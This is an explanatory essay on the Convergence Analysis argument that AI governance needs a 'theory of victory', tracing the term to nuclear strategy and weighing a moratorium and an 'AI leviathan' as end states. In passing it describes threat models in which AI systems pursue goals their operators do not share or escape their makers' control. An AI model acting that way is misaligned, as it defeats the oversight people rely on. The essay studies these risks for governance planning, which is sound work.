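# The Convergence Analysis argument that AI governance needs a theory of victory

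## What the essay is and where the idea of a theory of victory comes from

AI governance is the work of building the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Many people who do this work fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently without control of its future. On 21 June 2024 Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock, researchers at the think tank Convergence Analysis, published an essay for that audience called *AI governance needs a theory of victory*. They posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites that host much of the debate about catastrophic risk from AI. Katzke and Bullock ask people and organisations in AI governance to say, publicly when appropriate, what lasting safety from AI would look like and how the world could get there.

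Katzke and Bullock conclude that AI governance should aim at a state in which the risk of catastrophe from AI is negligible, and that people will pursue that state more coherently if they describe it first. They sketch three candidates: a moratorium on AI development, an "AI leviathan" powerful enough to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI, and "defensive acceleration", or speeding up protective technologies. They judge all three plausible but difficult, and do not choose among them. They would like other researchers to propose new candidates, examine the existing ones properly, and work out who in the field is already pursuing which.

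### The terms

Katzke uses "existential risk" to include extinction, permanent disempowerment and permanent dystopia. *Existential security* is the condition in which that risk, which in this essay means risk from AI, is negligible indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully.

"Negligible" is a demanding standard because even a small annual risk accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe is a constant *p* per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A risk of 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century, as Katzke (2024) pointed out in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an earlier post in the same series. Over a long enough period, any constant risk approaches certainty, but the total can stay limited if the annual risk falls. If it starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total never passes about 18%.

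Katzke and Bullock also give a rough figure for the standard, saying that the "expected time to failure" should be several hundreds or thousands of years. This is looser than the definition it is meant to illustrate. If the yearly risk is constant, an expected wait of 1,000 years still leaves a nearly 10% chance of catastrophe in the first century, which few people would call negligible. The figure is consistent with the definition only if the risk keeps falling after the world has reached safety, which they allow for but do not require.

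Katzke and Bullock call the safe state an *endgame*, after chess, and open with José Raúl Capablanca's advice to study the endgame before everything else. A stable tyranny could be secure, so a good endgame must also *preserve optionality*, meaning that it leaves humanity able to choose among many futures later. It must therefore avoid *lock-in*, where values or institutions become so fixed that nobody can change them. They deliberately don't describe a flourishing world, only an endgame that keeps one possible.

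The other half of a theory of victory is the *strategy*, which describes how to reach the endgame. It has to be plausible, and it has to consist of actions somebody can take. Persuading every major AI company to voluntarily stop work at once is not plausible. An unforeseen technical barrier that halts AI progress forever would be welcome, but it is not a strategy because nobody can act on it.

Much of the uncertainty concerns *transformative AI* (TAI), meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive or how hard it will be to make safe. Katzke calls unknowns like these *strategic parameters*, a term he takes from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas for the uncertain features of the world that determine the best strategy. A *scenario* assigns a value to each parameter. A theory of victory should work in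 every plausible scenario, and Katzke and Bullock concede that a single endgame with a single strategy probably won't. They instead expect a set of conditionals, such as pursuing endgame A by strategy X in one scenario and endgame B by strategy Y in another. With enough conditionals, a theory of victory starts to look like a contingency plan, which makes their demand less strict than the essay's title suggests.

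A theory of victory describes how things go right, whereas a *threat model* describes how they go wrong. Katzke sorts threat models for AI into four kinds: deliberate misuse, such as an engineered pandemic; competitive pressure that pushes companies or states towards an outcome none of them wants; accidents in complex systems, of which the automated stock market crash of 2010 was a mild example; and AI systems that pursue goals their operators do not share. A theory of victory has to deal with all of these together, so it cannot simply be the reverse of one threat model. For example, if engineers find it easy to make AI systems do what their operators intend, most of the danger from disobedient systems is removed, but an operator could still use an obedient system to engineer a pandemic.

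### From nuclear strategy to AI governance

The phrase comes from military strategy. Colin Gray gave an early statement of the idea in *Nuclear Strategy* (1979). Americans were then debating SALT II, an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union, and Gray doubted the value of negotiating over weapons, or evaluating them, without a settled strategy for their use. American policy relied on deterring an attack by threatening assured destruction. Gray warned that if deterrence failed, the president could surrender or carry on without a clear strategy. In 1980 Gray and Keith Payne published "Victory Is Possible" in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?* contrasts their school with the Nixon administration, which had accepted "sufficiency" instead of victory as its measure of nuclear forces.

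The most explicit definition of a theory of victory is by Brad Roberts, who was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear and missile defense policy from 2009 to 2013. He combined the dictionary definitions of "theory" and "victory" to get "a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy". In *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*, Roberts (2020) argued that Russia and China each had a theory of victory for a conflict with the United States. They planned to influence American decisions by inflicting harm and threatening worse. He argued that the United States and its allies had powerful tools but no coherent idea of how to use them to achieve an objective. Without one, he thought, they might lose, or win in a way that led to the next conflict.

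That diagnosis, of a gap in concepts more than in capabilities, applies quite well to AI governance, but other parts of the military idea fit poorly. Roberts had in mind an opponent whose decisions one can influence and a conflict that ends, whereas AI governance has no single opponent and its end state would have to last for centuries. Katzke and Bullock cover the military origin in two sentences and name no strategist. They borrow the general form, a goal joined to a way of reaching it.

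AI governance researchers were using the term "theory of victory" at least two years before the essay. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) surveys the part of the field that works on AI out of concern for the very long-term future, which Clarke guessed to be around 60 people. Clarke mostly sorts this work by how close it is to practice, from research on high-level goals to the civil servants who carry out a policy. Near the end, he mentions that the field could instead be sorted by theories of victory, which he explains as "complete stories about how humanity successfully navigates the transition" to advanced AI, but he does not sort it that way himself.

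People used the term "theory of victory" in different ways. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who was new to the concept, took it to mean a vision of the best case, in which one picks the top 5%, 1% or 0.1% of possible futures and asks what had to happen to get there. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, replied in a comment that he used the term more broadly, for any outcome that counts as success, whether that is the top 5% of outcomes or the top 20%. His theory of victory for climate change would include likelier outcomes than his theory of victory for AI, because he thought success with AI was less likely. The writer then edited the definition.

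Muehlhauser's version is also the one that fits the later essay, because Katzke and Bullock want a plan that works in as many scenarios as possible. Planning for the best future in a thousand may produce advice that is useless in the other 999.

### The Rethink Priorities survey

In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities put the question to 229 people it had reason to believe were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance. Its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, received 107 responses, a rate of 47%.

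The researchers asked respondents for their theory of victory, meaning the main high-level plan they would propose for how humanity could plausibly manage the development and deployment of TAI with "long-lasting good outcomes". They also asked how respondents would feel about funding going to each of 53 *intermediate goals*, which are more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" but less specific than a particular project. The researchers' example of a goal about as specific in global health was "develop better or cheaper malaria vaccines". Respondents could also suggest their own goals, and they estimated how likely an existential catastrophe from AI is and when TAI will arrive.

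Asking about the end and the means in one questionnaire is sensible because it lets the researchers check whether people with different theories of victory also want to fund different things. If they mostly want to fund the same things, their disagreement about the endgame matters less. But the researchers chose people from one intellectual community, so the responses cannot represent the views of governments or the AI industry.

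Michael Aird and Max Räuker announced the survey on the forum in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023). At first they released the summary of results only to readers who requested access. In July 2023 Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link, because his view of the risks and benefits had changed and the folder had apparently reached the limit on individual sharing. More than a hundred people in the field had already answered a question about their theories of victory before Katzke and Bullock asked people to state theirs publicly, but a policy still restricted how readers could share the results.

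The broad categories did become public, because Katzke listed them. Räuker and Aird distinguished five theories of victory:

- An international regime monitors AI development and prevents unsafe systems.
- The United States, probably with allies, uses its geopolitical influence to the same end, for instance through control of the semiconductor supply chain.
- The leading AI companies come to give safety more priority, and coordinate among themselves.
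- A single laboratory builds a minimal AI system that does what its makers intend, and uses it to end the period of acute danger.
- Humanity tries many ways of reducing risk, keeps its institutions competent and adaptable, and "muddles through".

The first has something in common with the moratorium in the 2024 essay, and the fourth is close to the AI leviathan. Defensive acceleration is missing from the list because the term dates only from 2023. The fifth, muddling through with good institutions, has no counterpart among the essay's three candidates. This omission matters because someone who thinks it is too early to pick an endgame would recommend roughly that approach.

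### Convergence Analysis and its series

Convergence Analysis began in 2017 as a research collaboration between David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain. *Announcing Convergence Analysis* (Kristoffersson and Cheng, 2024) described it in March 2024 as a non-profit with a team of ten. Bullock was a senior researcher there and had edited *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. The essay on theories of victory came out of scenario research, one of the group's three programmes.

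Katzke's scenario-planning post of 10 February 2024 explained the reasoning behind that programme. Forecasting had done badly on AI. In one tournament on existential risks, skilled forecasters and subject experts debated for months, but their estimates did not converge. Katzke therefore proposed testing strategies against several possible futures, as well as trying to predict which one will occur. But the number of scenarios grows quickly as parameters are added. Three possible dates for human-level AI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe give nine scenarios, which a person can think through one by one. Katzke cites a study of EU competition law whose parameters combine into 486 scenarios. Another study had 14 parameters and 15,116,544 scenarios, which the researchers reduced to four using expert forecasts and a computational method.

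These figures make it hard to meet the later requirement that a theory of victory be robust across all plausible scenarios. Even if most of the fifteen million combinations are implausible, nobody could check a strategy against the rest by hand. Katzke and Bullock assess each of their three candidates on general grounds, without testing it against a set of scenarios.

In the same post, Katzke observed that researchers had published much less on theories of victory than on threat models. He discussed two attempts to list theories of victory: the five categories from the survey and a set of six "good TAI transition scenarios" by Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues. Two of the six scenarios depend largely on luck. In one, making AI safe turns out to be much easier than expected, which Katzke called more of a hope than a plan. In the other, the first transformative system is safe by chance. On 3 May,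 *AI Clarity* (Bullock, Katzke and colleagues, 2024), the programme's research agenda, announced that a post on theories of victory was in preparation.

The definition became stricter between February and June. In February, a theory of victory meant a description of, and pathway to, averting existential catastrophe, and in May it meant a scenario that averts one. Both definitions include averting catastrophe by luck, although Katzke had already said in February that a good theory of victory should guide action. The definition in the June essay requires a lasting state of safety and a strategy that somebody can carry out, and it explicitly excludes luck.

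Katzke declined to choose a theory of victory in the June essay, but returned to the subject in December 2024 with *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). *The Manhattan Trap* argues against an American race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that the assumptions that might motivate such a race also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of great power war, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy. This counts against one of the June essay's routes to an AI leviathan, in which the first country or company to build TAI uses it to stop everyone else.

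BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, included the essay as optional reading in the 2026 version of its AI governance course, in a unit called *Visions of Victory*. In an undated set of notes on the essay, BlueDot says it wants much the same thing from a "strategy" and asks whether a theory of victory is "maybe less action-oriented". By Katzke and Bullock's definition it should not be, since a strategy is one of its two parts, but they only sketch their own three strategies. The unit's required reading starts with *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for how to act without knowing which kind of future is coming.

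## The case for choosing an end state first

Katzke and Bullock argue that AI governance has to aim at a state in which existential risk is negligible. They expect someone to recommend managing the risk indefinitely instead, as people do with most dangers. Aviation regulators, for example, keep lowering the risk of crashes but don't expect to eliminate it. Katzke and Bullock answer that this approach cannot work for an existential risk, because any risk above negligible will end in catastrophe if it lasts long enough.

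If that is right, humanity needs a safe end state sooner or later. But people might reach one without having pictured it beforehand, so Katzke and Bullock need two further practical claims to show that someone should describe it now. The first is that pursuing a single outcome is easier than avoiding several dangers. The second is that people who leave their goals unstated may undermine one another.

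### Does lasting risk always end in catastrophe?

If the risk stays constant at 0.2% a year, the expected wait until catastrophe is 500 years. Humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving 500 years and a 14% chance of surviving 1,000.

Now suppose the risk starts five times higher, at 1%, but shrinks by 5% every year. The chance of surviving forever is then about 82%. This follows from a formula in *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008). If *p* is the chance of surviving the first year, and the risk is multiplied each year by a constant *b* that is less than 1, the chance of surviving forever is *p* raised to the power 1/(1 − *b*). (Strictly, *b* multiplies the logarithm of the survival chance, but for small risks the difference hardly matters.) Eubanks calls this exponent the "years at risk". Here *b* is 0.95, so the years at risk come to 20. The risk over the whole future is the same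 as the risk over 20 years at the starting level, and 0.99 to the power 20 is about 0.82.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show in *Existential Risk and Growth* that permanent survival is possible only if the risk falls fast enough for its sum over all time to be finite. A yearly risk of 1%, then a half of 1%, then a third, then a quarter, and so on fails this test because the sum grows without limit. But on that path humanity would still have about a 93% chance of lasting a thousand years and an 87% chance of lasting a million. Catastrophe can therefore be "all but certain" in the very long run, as Katzke and Bullock put it, even in a future that few people alive today would worry about.

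Even a constant risk is tolerable if it is tiny and the future is finite. *What is existential security*, a forum post connected with earlier work at Convergence Analysis, gives the example of a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years. The post summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which recommends a "risk budget" for humanity's entire future. In Ord's example, the risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, which leaves a better than 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

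Katzke knew about the exception, since his February post listed "sustainability" among the conditions for a good theory of victory, meaning that the risk should ideally keep falling instead of settling at a low level. He added that people might first have to pursue something more achievable, to gain time for a sustainable plan. The June essay omits this qualification from its premise. The corrected premise would be that catastrophe is all but certain unless the risk falls fast enough or becomes extremely small.

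The correction matters because ongoing management might be what makes the risk fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model something like this. New technologies keep making the world more dangerous, and a planner repeatedly decides how much consumption to give up for safety. As society gets richer, extra consumption is worth less and the future is worth more, so the planner spends more on safety. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the risk rises, peaks and then falls quickly enough to make permanent survival possible. Security in the model comes from a long series of sensible trade-offs, without anyone choosing an end state. Katzke and Bullock say such trade-offs cannot suffice.

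However, the model has one planner who always chooses the best policy, while AI development has many companies and several governments, each of which can impose risks on the others. There is also no guarantee that the risk will fall. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad examined three arguments that humanity is in a short dangerous period that will be followed by very low ongoing risk, and found none of them convincing. So safety without a chosen end state is mathematically possible, but somebody still has to explain why the risk would decline. A theory of victory is one way to do that.

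Eubanks also gives a reason the explanation should cover every kind of danger. If someone keeps a file on one more independent hard drive each year, and replaces any that fail, the data may have a decent chance of lasting forever. But if there is any constant chance that a single event destroys all the drives, the chance of lasting forever drops to zero. For AI, reducing the risk of accidents would not be enough if the risk of deliberate misuse stayed fixed.

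### How long is long enough?

Katzke and Bullock's rough standard, an expected wait of several hundred or several thousand years before a catastrophe, is too loose if the risk should stay negligible indefinitely. It might still suit the other half of their definition, which requires only enough time to plan humanity's future.

That depends on how long the planning takes. If the risk is constant and the expected wait is 500 years, humanity can be 95% confident of getting through only about 25 years. With an expected wait of 5,000 years, that rises to about 250 years.

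Katzke and Bullock suggest that humanity might use the time for a "long reflection", a period spent working out what it values before it does anything irreversible. The forum article *Long reflection* collects proponents' estimates of how long this would take, including "centuries (or more)" from Ord, tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million years from the philosopher William MacAskill. At a constant risk of 0.2% a year, the chance of lasting even 10,000 years is about two in a billion. The stated standard therefore suits a planning period of a few decades, or at most a couple of centuries.

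### Why describe the goal now?

Katzke and Bullock use chess to illustrate the advantage of a positive goal. New players often lose to traps in the opening. They could study each trap separately, but many find it easier to learn an opening system such as the London System. This is an arrangement of pieces that they can build without thinking much about the opponent's replies. Similarly, people in AI governance might find it easier to work towards one safe arrangement than to deal separately with misuse, accidents, competition and disobedient systems.

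The chess analogy has two weaknesses. Players trust the London System because people have played it in a huge number of games, whereas nobody has tried an AI endgame. The London System is also an opening that puts the pieces on good squares before the player knows how the game will end, so it resembles general preparation at least as much as choosing an end state. Capablanca's advice about studying endgames fits the thesis better.

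A chosen endgame must also, in one sense, be harder to reach than safety in general. Any particular safe arrangement is only one way to avoid catastrophe, so the chance of achieving it cannot exceed the chance of avoiding catastrophe somehow. Katzke and Bullock can accept this because their claim is about planning. They argue that people act more effectively when they can work backwards from a definite target. That is plausible, and they hedge it ("what's easier might be more likely to succeed"), but they offer no evidence beyond the analogy. Planners would also still have to check each danger, because the endgame has to handle all of them.

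In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, MacAskill gives a different reason to describe a goal. He argues that without a positive vision, humanity will get whatever markets and geopolitics produce, and there is little reason to expect that to be close to the best it could do. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with their life can still see that a good education will keep their options open. An endgame in Katzke and Bullock's sense is also an intermediate state, but it only has to make a good future possible, not likely.

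The argument about coordination is stronger. Katzke and Bullock warn that a policy aimed at one danger can accidentally make another harder to deal with, and that people in the field may already be pursuing incompatible theories of victory without realising it. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues likewise say in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* that the policy objectives worth pursuing depend greatly on how one thinks the transition to powerful AI can succeed.

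The LessWrong comments on *AI governance needs a theory of victory* contain an example of such a conflict. One reader thought an AI leviathan was the only workable approach that would still let humanity expand beyond Earth. They also thought many steps towards defensive acceleration were counterproductive for building a leviathan, and wanted to persuade people to abandon those steps until technology favoured defence. Someone who funds both kinds of work would want to know about this conflict, but would be unlikely to notice it if both sides only said they were "reducing AI risk".

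Disclosure does not settle the conflict, though, and agreement might have its own drawbacks. Leong (2026) argues in *Path to Victory* that a consensus on the exact limits of the AI safety problem would probably do net harm, because it would make it easier to neglect some value or threat completely. This is an argument against making everyone adopt a single theory, but Katzke and Bullock don't propose that.

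Stating a theory can also provoke the people it is aimed at. Katzke and Futerman point out that American advocates of building superintelligence first have given China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. They cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A rival that takes such a plan seriously might attack before the project is complete. The June essay's request that people publish their theories only "when appropriate" is therefore important, but it weakens the coordination argument, because the plans most likely to conflict with other people's may also be the ones people have most reason to keep secret.

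### The five criteria and the rule for choosing work

Katzke and Bullock set five criteria for a theory of victory. Its endgame must be secure and keep options open, its strategy must be plausible and prescribe action, and the theory as a whole must be robust.

Some of these criteria conflict. The forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes the economist Robin Hanson on why it would be hard to keep options open for centuries. He argues that ordinary choices, made by many people for similar reasons, add up within decades to changes that could be reversed only at enormous cost. Preventing this, he says, would take global coordination far stronger and more intrusive than preventing nuclear war or pandemics would. If he is right, a power strong enough to keep every option open would itself create a serious risk of lock-in. Katzke and Bullock mainly want to avoid locking in a dystopian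 or mediocre future, so this objection is weaker against them than against supporters of a very long reflection. But they don't say how much irreversible change a good endgame may allow.

The Convergence Analysis researchers set the bar for plausibility quite low. For instance, they call a moratorium plausible even though they think it would need unprecedented global coordination. The criterion therefore does little to rank the plans that pass it.

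Robustness is harder to satisfy because the conditions that make up a scenario have to be judged together. In a hypothetical example from Katzke's scenario-planning post, a later arrival of human-level AI looks better than an early one, and easy safety looks better than hard safety, when each is considered separately. But if safety turns out to be easy, an early arrival might be better because people would get the benefits sooner. Katzke and Bullock's if-then plans help only if people can tell which condition has come true in time to act on it, and the poor record of AI forecasting makes that doubtful. A usable plan would therefore have to name the observable signs that should prompt a switch in strategy.

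Katzke and Bullock also consider the benefits of advanced AI, which might help protect humanity from nuclear, biological and climate risks. If two theories of victory reduce the risk from AI equally, they prefer the one that gives humanity those benefits sooner.

Katzke and Bullock recommend that people with no clear favourite among the theories prefer work that supports several of them, because it leaves more options for later, even if nobody yet knows what those options will be. Their examples are raising public awareness of AI risk and expanding the capabilities of AI governance organisations. If little work of this kind exists, they say, it may be better to "go all in" on one theory or a small group of compatible theories.

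Katzke and Bullock therefore don't reject work done without a chosen end state, and their rule brings them close to people who would build general capacity first. But they add a test of whether a project supports several theories of victory, which requires at least a list of possible end states. Even their own examples can give mixed results. Public awareness of AI risk would probably help a moratorium, but an alarmed public might hinder a company that hoped to build an AI leviathan before anyone could stop it.

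### The nuclear case

Katzke and Bullock's main historical evidence comes from the years after the Second World War, when scientists and public figures proposed end states for nuclear weapons. Before then, the war had made restraint very difficult. Otto Frisch, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, later explained why anyone had started work on the bomb: "We were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious". German scientists had probably had the same idea.

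In 1945 only the United States could make an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union did not test one until 1949. Katzke and Bullock think that nuclear weapons became an existential risk only later, with the hydrogen bomb and much larger arsenals, so there was a period when international control could have prevented that risk. Niels Bohr tried to get the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate before an arms race began. President Roosevelt was interested but deferred to Winston Churchill, and the effort failed after Bohr's meeting with Churchill went badly. Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, called for world government and thought it might win Russian cooperation in the long run even if Russia stayed out at first. Albert Einstein compared three policies: a preventive war, a world of nuclear-armed states, and an offer to the Soviet bloc to join a federal world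 government. He expected the first two to end in a war that would destroy civilisation. He reasoned that if the Soviets refused the offer, "we lose nothing not already lost".

In an essay written shortly after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell also wanted an international authority, with the sole power to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium supplies and enough armed force to protect both. But he thought the United States could use its temporary superiority to impose this arrangement. It could insist that every country disarm except itself and any close allies with which it shared military secrets. If that took one or two wars, he expected them to be short. Einstein disagreed with proposals of this kind. He said that no military leader had suggested the bomb alone could force a Russian surrender, and that a preventive war would need a ground invasion of Europe and Asia. Even victory,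 he argued, would leave Western Europe in ruins and the winners policing the Soviet Union for generations.

Russell and Einstein wanted a similar endgame but disagreed about whether force was a plausible way to reach it, which illustrates why Katzke and Bullock separate the endgame from the strategy. The case fits their larger thesis less well, because famous people described end states clearly and publicly, and governments adopted none of them. *Winning arms races*, on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that once it was obvious that Germany and Japan had no serious rival project, the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked what would happen after the United States got the bomb and the Soviet Union wanted one too. On this account, the people who lacked an answer were the ones with the power to act on it. If the same is true of AI, researchers' theories of victory will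 matter mainly to the extent that companies and governments adopt them.

The world ended up with deterrence. Katzke and Bullock do not count this as existential security, because the threat of mutual destruction prevents war only to the extent that nuclear-armed states act rationally. They acknowledge that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But that record is compatible with a dangerous level of risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since the Soviet test of 1949, the world would still have had about a 46% chance of avoiding one until now.

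AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect both postwar proposals. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence could pursue goals of its own, and the state that built it could lose control of it. This may give states a selfish reason for restraint that they did not have in 1945. But AI also has enormous civilian uses, so states would lose more by giving it up than by giving up the bomb. A monopoly on AI would also be harder to keep, because a trained model, unlike a warhead, can be copied by a thief.

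### Can a theory of victory work without a record of failure?

A reader of the forum version rejected the whole approach, arguing that theories of victory come from studying what has failed in war and that no comparable record exists for AI. The reader also said that Katzke and Bullock had only proposed "a few different strategies", and that these were not well thought out.

Military theories of victory owe less to experience than the objection assumes, though it is right that there are no past transitions to advanced AI to learn from. Bartholomees complains in *Theory of Victory* that people have written for centuries about how to win wars, mostly without even a rudimentary theory of what victory is. Colin Gray had no war between nuclear-armed states to study when he asked for a theory of victory in 1979. A long record also does not prevent serious mistakes. Stigler (2025), in *Reason for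 Victory*, treats the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a test of the theories that leaders held beforehand, and finds that some senior American officials were as wrong as the Russians. The lack of a record for AI is a reason to hold any theory of victory tentatively, and equally a reason to distrust unstated plans, which nobody can criticise in advance.

The same reader also doubted that any monopoly could last. The reader argued that Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, had helped end the American one, and that an attacker with enough time and resources can break into any computer network. Someone who was evidently one of the essay's authors replied that the Soviet Union still needed several years to build a bomb after stealing the secrets, and that Russell's plan had relied on coercion, not secrecy. The reader answered that much of China's technological success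 had begun with industrial espionage, so no plan for a monopoly could ignore it. The author responded that if transformative AI gave its owner a decisive advantage, it could plausibly also protect that owner from hackers who lacked it, but did not endorse this view.

This answer covers theft only after the first transformative system is working, not during development, when the defenders do not yet have the system that is supposed to protect them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* judges that American security probably could not stop China from tracking technical progress inside American AI projects, especially if China made a determined effort.

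Six months after the exchange, Katzke had moved much closer to the reader's position. He and Futerman wrote that perfect security is impossible, and they too cited the leaks from the Manhattan Project. They also argued that better security would not make the plan work. If rivals can steal the research, they can keep pace and prevent a monopoly. If they cannot, they may attack the project before it succeeds, and strict security would make it an easier target by concentrating the work in fewer places.

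## The three end states the essay compares

One of the three end states in the Convergence Analysis essay is the AI leviathan, which involves a monopoly on advanced AI, the plan Katzke came to doubt. The leviathan is largely a response to the difficulty of enforcing a moratorium, so this section covers the moratorium first.

### An AI moratorium

A moratorium would indefinitely ban AI development beyond a set threshold. International institutions would enforce it by controlling who gets large amounts of computing power and what they do with it.

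Katzke and Bullock draw on two versions of the idea. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would have humanity stop short of building general-purpose systems that rival human experts. He argues that weaker systems can provide nearly all the benefits people really want. Humanity could still build the stronger ones later if it learned to make them safe, but a decision to build them would be very hard to reverse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would shut down every large computing cluster, including those run by governments and armed forces. He would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lower the cap as training becomes more efficient, and have states destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike if necessary.

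Katzke and Bullock think a moratorium would guarantee security "as long as it's successful", but that is true of any ban on a dangerous technology, so it is of little use to a planner. They also think it would preserve optionality, since people could keep using weaker AI and lift the ban once they had good safeguards. They call a moratorium plausible and prescriptive but worry about compliance. A country that suspects its rivals of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too, and even a country without rivals would be giving up a very valuable technology.

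Katzke and Bullock consider the record of international cooperation mixed. Nuclear nonproliferation has largely worked since the end of the Cold War, with North Korea as their one exception (Pakistan, which first tested a bomb in 1998, is arguably another). Disarmament has gone less well. They compare computing power with fossil fuels, another resource that is dangerous to use without limits and that governments have mostly failed to restrain. But states did stop testing ever larger bombs and cut their arsenals, and Katzke and Bullock credit renewable energy with a decline in carbon dioxide emissions. This example is weaker than they suggest, because global emissions were still reaching record highs in 2024. They also doubt that these successes carry over to AI. Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned opinion against the bomb, and climate change built up slowly enough for experts to agree and for engineers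 to develop alternatives.

A reader on LessWrong objected that controlling data centres would not be enough to maintain a permanent ban. As algorithms improve, people can do more with the same hardware, so governments would eventually have to control, confiscate or destroy every home computer and smartphone. The reply was that this depends on how far algorithms can improve. If physical limits or enforcement stop the improvement, governments need to police only computers above a certain size. The objector answered that algorithms need to improve only until a laptop can run a powerful model, and expected most technical experts to find that feasible in theory.

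Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or about 59,000 over ten years. A home graphics card that does 50 trillion useful operations a second would need more than 600 years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations. After a decade of such progress, it could train an equally able model in about four days, if it had enough memory. Nobody knows whether the trend can last that long. But the objector also thought that a temporary moratorium could work for 10 or 20 years by controlling only data centres, which looks optimistic on these figures unless algorithmic progress slows.

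Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, would slow them down by banning the research. Their draft agreement starts with a coalition led by the United States and China. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The upper limit is about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would also track down existing chips, since these might be enough to train something dangerous. People could still use existing models and develop narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

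The research ban looks like the shakiest part of the plan. Scher and colleagues think governments could police it because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But research is harder to detect than a data centre, which draws a lot of power and shows up in satellite images, because ideas can spread in conversation. A single idea can also matter a great deal. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress. The small number of experts would also stop being a limit if AI systems could do the research, though the draft is meant to halt development before that point.

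Scher and colleagues judged their draft technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will to do so did not exist. They intend the ban to be temporary. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of success in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and a globally monitored project to develop the technology cautiously. A temporary ban fits the part of Katzke and Bullock's definition that requires only enough time to plan humanity's future, but somebody would still need a theory of what comes after it.

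The idea is now a bill in the US Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September 2026 with support from several employees of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has established rules and a process for reviewing models. People who violate the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is a much lower bar than the one Scher and colleagues use, which is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

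Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reported on 2 December that the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers, though President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto it. An American ban would be only a first step towards the end state Katzke and Bullock describe. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, but other countries would have to want them too.

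### An AI leviathan

A leviathan would use well-controlled transformative AI (TAI) to enforce the ban. The first country or company to develop TAI might set up the leviathan alone, or several might create it together to avoid a dangerous rivalry, in which case it could be an international agency.

Katzke and Bullock take the idea of the leviathan from two writers who meant different things by it. Samuel Hammond, an economist, describes it partly as a warning. He sees liberal democracy as precariously balanced between state collapse and a global AI power that keeps order through Chinese-style surveillance, and he argues for a "bounded leviathan" that people could still control. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an agency that enforces treaties between rival powers. He places it after the transition to superintelligence, so it is little help in getting through the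 transition itself. By then, its creators may themselves be superintelligent and so more likely to design it well.

The Convergence Analysis essay rates the leviathan as plausible, at least if engineers have solved how to control it. It is also prescriptive, though Katzke and Bullock admit that the plan is "clearly underspecified". They don't know who should build the system, when to empower it, or how to make it represent humanity's collective interests. Lock-in is a serious danger because people might be unable to correct a mistake in an enforcer that nobody can resist. Hammond's bounds would help, but whatever lets people control the leviathan could also let a malicious or foolish person misuse it.

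Katzke and Bullock say that a leviathan isn't worth the risk if the first TAI system is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a leviathan.

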